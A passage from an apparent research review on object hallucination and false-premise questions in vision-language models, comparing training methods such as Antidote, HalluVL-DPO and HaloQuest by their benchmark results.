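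| | Original | Web positives | Some Objects365 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out misleading images answered "no" | 0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| AMBER existence accuracy | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Object recall, ImageNet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Object recall, COCO | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.8% |
| Object recall, Objects365 | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| VQAv2 accuracy | 83.1% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| TextVQA accuracy | 57.6% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
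| COCO caption score (CIDEr) | 124.5 | 123.2 | 121.3 |

After the first run, the model's recall on Objects365 fell by 12 points, although two-thirds of its training answers were "yes". Augustin and colleagues suggest that the web positives were too easy, because they showed the object prominently, while objects in Objects365 are often small. The second run supports this explanation, since recall rose on all three collections. Part of that gain could come from familiarity, because the Objects365 training and test photographs share a source. COCO's test photographs don't share that source, at least not directly, and recall on them still rose by almost five points.

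Protecting recall in the second run also reduced the share of held-out misleading images that the model rejected, by 20 points compared with the first run. Small losses remained in question answering and captioning. POPE accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, a change small enough that label errors in POPE could explain it.

On DASH-B, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% after the second run. Augustin and colleagues give two different recall figures for the untrained model, so how much of this gain reflects better discrimination depends on which figure is used. The values of $d'$ (sensitivity) and $c$ (criterion) are calculated from their rates.

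| PaliGemma-3B on DASH-B | Object recall | True negative rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, from the fine-tuning results | 86.4% | 26.4% | 56.4% | 0.47 | −0.86 |
| Before, from the benchmark results | 97.7% | 26.4% | 62.0% | 1.36 | −1.31 |
| After | 90.0% | 45.9% | 68.0% | 1.18 | −0.69 |

The trained model is much better than the first baseline at telling present objects from absent ones. Compared with the second baseline, it just answers "yes" less often, and its recall is almost eight points lower. The first comparison is probably fairer, because both figures come from the same set of results and recall also rose on the other three collections. But the 11.6-point gain in accuracy is only approximate.

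The training and test images also come from the same search method, and the questions use nearly the same wording. The two sets shouldn't share any misleading images, because the training set kept only images for which Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision answered "no", while DASH-B kept only those for which they answered "yes". Very similar images could still be in both.

*FINER*'s preference training, which used other images, raised DASH scores by at most 6.2 points.

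### PaliGemma's answers depend on the wording

PaliGemma's pretraining included questions about absent objects, in the form "Is {thing} in the image?" To see whether PaliGemma's errors depended on the wording, Augustin and colleagues asked about the misleading images again with 11 other phrasings. The table shows how often each model still answered "yes" to four of these phrasings, averaged over the images from the two versions of DASH. Each model saw the images that had misled it in the original search.

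| Question | PaliGemma-3B | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is ... in the image?" | 31% | 89% | 70% |
| "Is ... visible in the image?" | 43% | 81% | 66% |
| "Is there a ... in this image?" | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| "Does this image have a ...?" | 87% | 88% | 79% |

PaliGemma answered "yes" 71.6% of the time on average across all 11 phrasings, compared with 31% for the phrase from its training. The LLaVA-NeXT models had no such training, and the same phrase didn't make them unusually cautious. Augustin and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma's training made it more robust on questions similar to those it was trained on, but not on less similar ones.

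PaliGemma may instead have learned to say "no" more readily whenever it receives that phrase, whatever the image shows. The comparison covers only images without the object, so it can't rule this out. In either case, a model trained with a single template could do well on a test that uses that template and much worse when a user phrases the question differently.

Fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's score on held-out images from 0% to 57.6%. The score started at 0% by design because all of these images had misled the model, so almost any change to the model or the question would raise it. On the similar images in the wording experiment, the model answered "no" 69% of the time without fine-tuning when the question used the phrase from pretraining.

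### Denying that there is a car, then naming its brand

*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out that when a question has a false premise, the model has to detect on its own that the question assumes the presence of an absent object.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Antidote*, found that a model can answer a direct question about an object correctly and still accept a false premise about it. One model, trained with HACL's false captions, correctly answered that there was no car in a picture. When the researchers asked it "What is the brand of the car?", it answered as if the car were there.

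They built CP-Bench to measure the problem. Its main test has 500 questions about missing objects and 500 about present ones. The missing objects are plausible for the scene, such as a railway in a picture related to trains. Models answer in free text, and GPT-4o judges whether they handled the premise correctly.

LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected only 3.0% of the false premises, and 2.4% after HA-DPO's preference training. Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) rejected 13.2%, Qwen2-VL-72B 33.3% and GPT-4o 88.8%. Wu and colleagues suspect that heavy instruction tuning teaches models to follow a question without examining it. The low scores of otherwise strong models fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the amount of instruction tuning.

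### Antidote: using the model's corrected answers

Antidote makes its training pairs from generated images. For a kitchen without a refrigerator, the steps would be as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V2, writes a short caption, lists the objects in the scene, and proposes plausible objects to leave out, such as a refrigerator.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 generates the kitchen, with "refrigerator" in the negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid. Grounding DINO checks the result, and a refrigerator that appears anyway comes off the list of absent objects.
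3. The model in training answers "What colour is the refrigerator?" and might say "white". It then answers again with a hint that there is no refrigerator.
4. The hinted answer becomes the accepted one and the original answer the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on this pair without the hint.

Wu and colleagues used 5,000 questions with false premises, 5,000 with true premises, 2,000 about whether an object was present and 8,000 requests for descriptions. They added the true premises because early models trained only on false premises became too cautious.

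F1 for detecting false premises on CP-Bench rose from 5.7 to 78.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 17.3 to 83.5 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The 13B model rejected 78.3% of false premises, up from 9.6%. Its precision and recall imply that it also wrongly challenged about 9% of true premises, up from 2%. Overall, it became much better at telling true premises from false ones, with $d'$ rising from about 0.7 to 2.1. The scenes may have been familiar, though, because CP-Bench's photographs and the captions behind the training images both come from the CC3M collection.

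On POPE, average accuracy for the 7B model rose from 85.2% to 88.1%. By the formula used earlier, the true negative rate rose from about 79% to 90%, but recall fell from about 92% to 86%.

Wu and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the same corrected answers and tried different LoRA ranks, since a higher rank lets training change the model more. The CP-Bench scores here come from a second set of 1,000 questions, made with the same generated-image method as the training data.

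| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CP-Bench F1 | POPE F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 67.8 | 85.1 | 59.6 |
| DPO, rank 32 | 12.7 | 86.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO, rank 64 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 65.4 |
| DPO, rank 128 | 87.8 | 85.7 | 47.3 |

DPO at rank 64 beat SFT on all three tests, as in *FINER*, but its advantage depended on the rank. At rank 32, the model learned almost nothing about false premises. At rank 128, its score on MMBench, a test of general ability, fell by 17 points, and at rank 256 the model collapsed. The comparison includes only one SFT result, so better SFT settings might have narrowed the gap.

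### HalluScope: asking about the same object in two ways

The car example shows that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, and *When Prompts Override Vision* measures how often this happens. Its test, HalluScope, includes both a direct question and a false-premise question about the same absent object. For a baseball scene without a cap, for example, the direct question is "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" and the false-premise question is what logo appears on the batter's cap. Two more questions are about a bat, which is present, and a statue, which is absent and doesn't fit the scene.

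The table gives results on the 3,000 COCO images for which the objects came from COCO's own categories.

| Model | Present objects confirmed | Plausible absent objects rejected when asked directly | False premises about the same objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 94.8% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D (2024) | 97.5% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 92.5% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
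| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 94.0% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 98.6% | 64.9% | 41.6% |

For at least 48% of the images, LLaVA-1.5-7B denied that an object was there and then accepted a question that assumed it was. Poor vision can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because both use the same images and objects.

Molmo's training included requests to point to things that weren't in the image, but the model still accepted most of the false premises, so those requests weren't enough to prevent this kind of error.

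The test's labels for absent objects came from an object detector and a vision-language model, so some may be wrong. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Before any training to reject false premises, Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 58% of them across all of HalluScope but only 19% on CP-Bench in the same paper's tests.

### HalluVL-DPO: what the gains cost

The paper's training method, HalluVL-DPO, builds on Antidote's approach of generating images and using hints to obtain better and worse answers. It uses 20,000 examples, with a larger share of direct questions about objects than Antidote uses. It also adds pairs in which the object is present but the rejected answer gives it a wrong attribute.

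The paper compares this method with its own rerun of Antidote. With Antidote's original settings, the rerun rejected only 27.7% of CP-Bench's false premises, far from the result Wu and colleagues reported. The table shows the rerun's results with better settings found by a search. HalluScope scores are averages over its two sets of objects.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With Antidote (rerun) | With HalluVL-DPO | Qwen2-VL-7B | With HalluVL-DPO |
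|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalluScope** | | | | | |
| Present objects confirmed | 94.9% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Plausible absent objects rejected | 58.5% | 53.9% | 76.5% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| False premises rejected | 5.9% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 58.0% | 80.4% |
| **CP-Bench** | | | | | |
| False premises rejected | 0.5% | 78.5% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| True premises accepted | 100% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 88.0% | 75.3% |

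Both methods made the models much better at rejecting false premises, but the models also began to challenge true ones. After HalluVL-DPO, each model wrongly rejected or mishandled about a quarter of CP-Bench's questions about objects that were in the image. Qwen2-VL still became better at telling true premises from false ones, with $d'$ rising from 0.3 to about 1.0, so its improvement did not come only from rejecting more questions overall.

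LLaVA-1.5's improvement on direct questions about plausible absent objects is less impressive, because it rejected 18 percentage points more of these objects after training but also confirmed 7.5 points fewer of the present ones. Its $d'$, which measures how well it distinguishes present from absent objects, was 1.85 before training and 1.87 after, so a stricter threshold for saying "yes" could explain the whole change.

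In the Antidote rerun, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 82% of false premises after this training. When asked directly whether the same objects were present, it correctly said no for only 54%, slightly fewer than before. For at least 28% of the images, then, it challenged a question that assumed an absent object, such as one about a cap's logo, but said the object was there when asked directly. A model can therefore learn to challenge false premises without getting better at recognising that an object is absent. This is the reverse of the car problem, in which a model learned to deny an object but not to challenge questions that assumed it was there.

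An experiment that removed one type of training pair at a time supports the same conclusion. Removing a type mostly lowered scores on tests with similar questions, but removing the pairs with wrong attributes lowered scores on every test.

General tests don't always show when training has made a model worse at ordinary questions. Qwen2-VL's score rose from 81.1 to 82.2 on ScienceQA and from 64.6 to 65.7 on MM-Vet, while the share of true premises it accepted fell by almost 13 points. LLaVA-1.5's scores fell on both tests, from 65.5 to 62.7 on ScienceQA and from 38.0 to 34.5 on MM-Vet.

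A second version of HalluVL-DPO gives more weight to training pairs whose answers differ more clearly in meaning. After training with this version, Qwen2-VL rejected more of CP-Bench's false premises (75.0%) but accepted fewer of its true ones (69.6%). LLaVA-1.5 changed in the same way, by two to three points on each measure.

### HaloQuest: training with questions that people wrote

The *Antidote* and HalluVL-DPO pairs come from automated pipelines, while *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) relied more on people. Annotators looked at a picture and wrote one question that couldn't be answered from it and one that could, about a subtle detail. Language models produced further questions from statements that annotators had marked as true or false. Reviewers then discarded or revised questions that were too easy.

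The finished dataset has 7,748 questions about 3,157 pictures. Its 7,140 training questions consist of 2,698 with false premises, 2,973 that are visually difficult and 1,469 that can't be answered because the picture doesn't contain enough information. Many of the pictures are unlike COCO's. About 59% of the questions are about AI-generated art from online galleries, such as an image of a dog in a costume made of newspaper.

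Wang and colleagues trained four model versions from 2023 on VQA v2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs, and then on a mixture of VQA v2 and HaloQuest. After training on VQA v2 alone, the models scored between 9.7% and 18.3% on HaloQuest. After training on the mixture, they scored between 25.8% and 35.5%, while their VQA v2 accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 0.7 points. The added training hadn't made the models too cautious to answer ordinary questions, at least not in the VQA v2 format, which was still part of their training.

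The next table compares the trained models with the original models, before any training on VQA v2, on each type of question. Human raters judged the answers.

| Model | False premises | Visually difficult | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-8B | 5.0% → 33.0% | 26.8% → 38.3% | 1.7% → 29.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 1.0% → 21.1% | 29.0% → 37.2% | 2.5% → 20.7% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 13.2% → 23.8% | 26.5% → 32.2% | 15.7% → 25.6% |
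| MiniGPT4-13B | 16.2% → 33.0% | 10.4% → 31.2% | 36.4% → 48.8% |

The trained models still answered at least two-thirds of the false-premise questions incorrectly. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) answered 80.4% correctly without this training, although it was tested only on pictures without people.

Scores on visually difficult questions also rose, whereas *FINER*'s training had left them unchanged or slightly lower. HaloQuest's training set contains almost 3,000 visually difficult questions with their answers, so the difference doesn't show that learning to reject false premises improves vision. No model was trained on the false-premise questions alone.

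BLIP2's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 36.6% on generated pictures and also improved on photographs, from 9.7% to 29.0%. The gains carried over somewhat to direct questions about objects. On a version of POPE with images from Visual Genome, MiniGPT4's accuracy in the random setting rose from 72% to 80%. Judging by the rounded figures, recall stayed near 75% while the true negative rate rose from about 68% to 85%. In the adversarial setting, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%.

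### Training in which every premise is true

Newer models can also learn to accept a question's premises from training that is unrelated to hallucination. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Describe, Don't Ask*, examined methods that teach Qwen3.5-9B to notice small details. One copy of the model is given a whole image, and another is given an enlarged crop of it. As the first copy answers a question about the crop, training moves its word probabilities towards the second's. All of the roughly 6,000 questions in the standard dataset are about something that is present in the image.

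In the published examples, models trained this way described a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter, a real dog when it showed a figurine, and oranges when it showed a bowl of strawberries. The paper's own method, CaptionOPD, uses the same images but replaces the questions with general requests, such as describing the region's colours or transcribing its text. The model trained with CaptionOPD identified what was in the picture and rejected the false premise.

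The examples fit the CompHall experiment, in which questions about present objects alone made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often. They don't show how common the problem is, because the paper reports no scores for questions with false premises. CaptionOPD's requests also cover many more details of each region, so the premises are not the only change. It averaged 71.6 across eight tests of fine detail, compared with 69.5 for the best question-based method. More accurate perception could therefore explain some of its advantage on false premises, particularly when the task is to tell a scooter from a bicycle.
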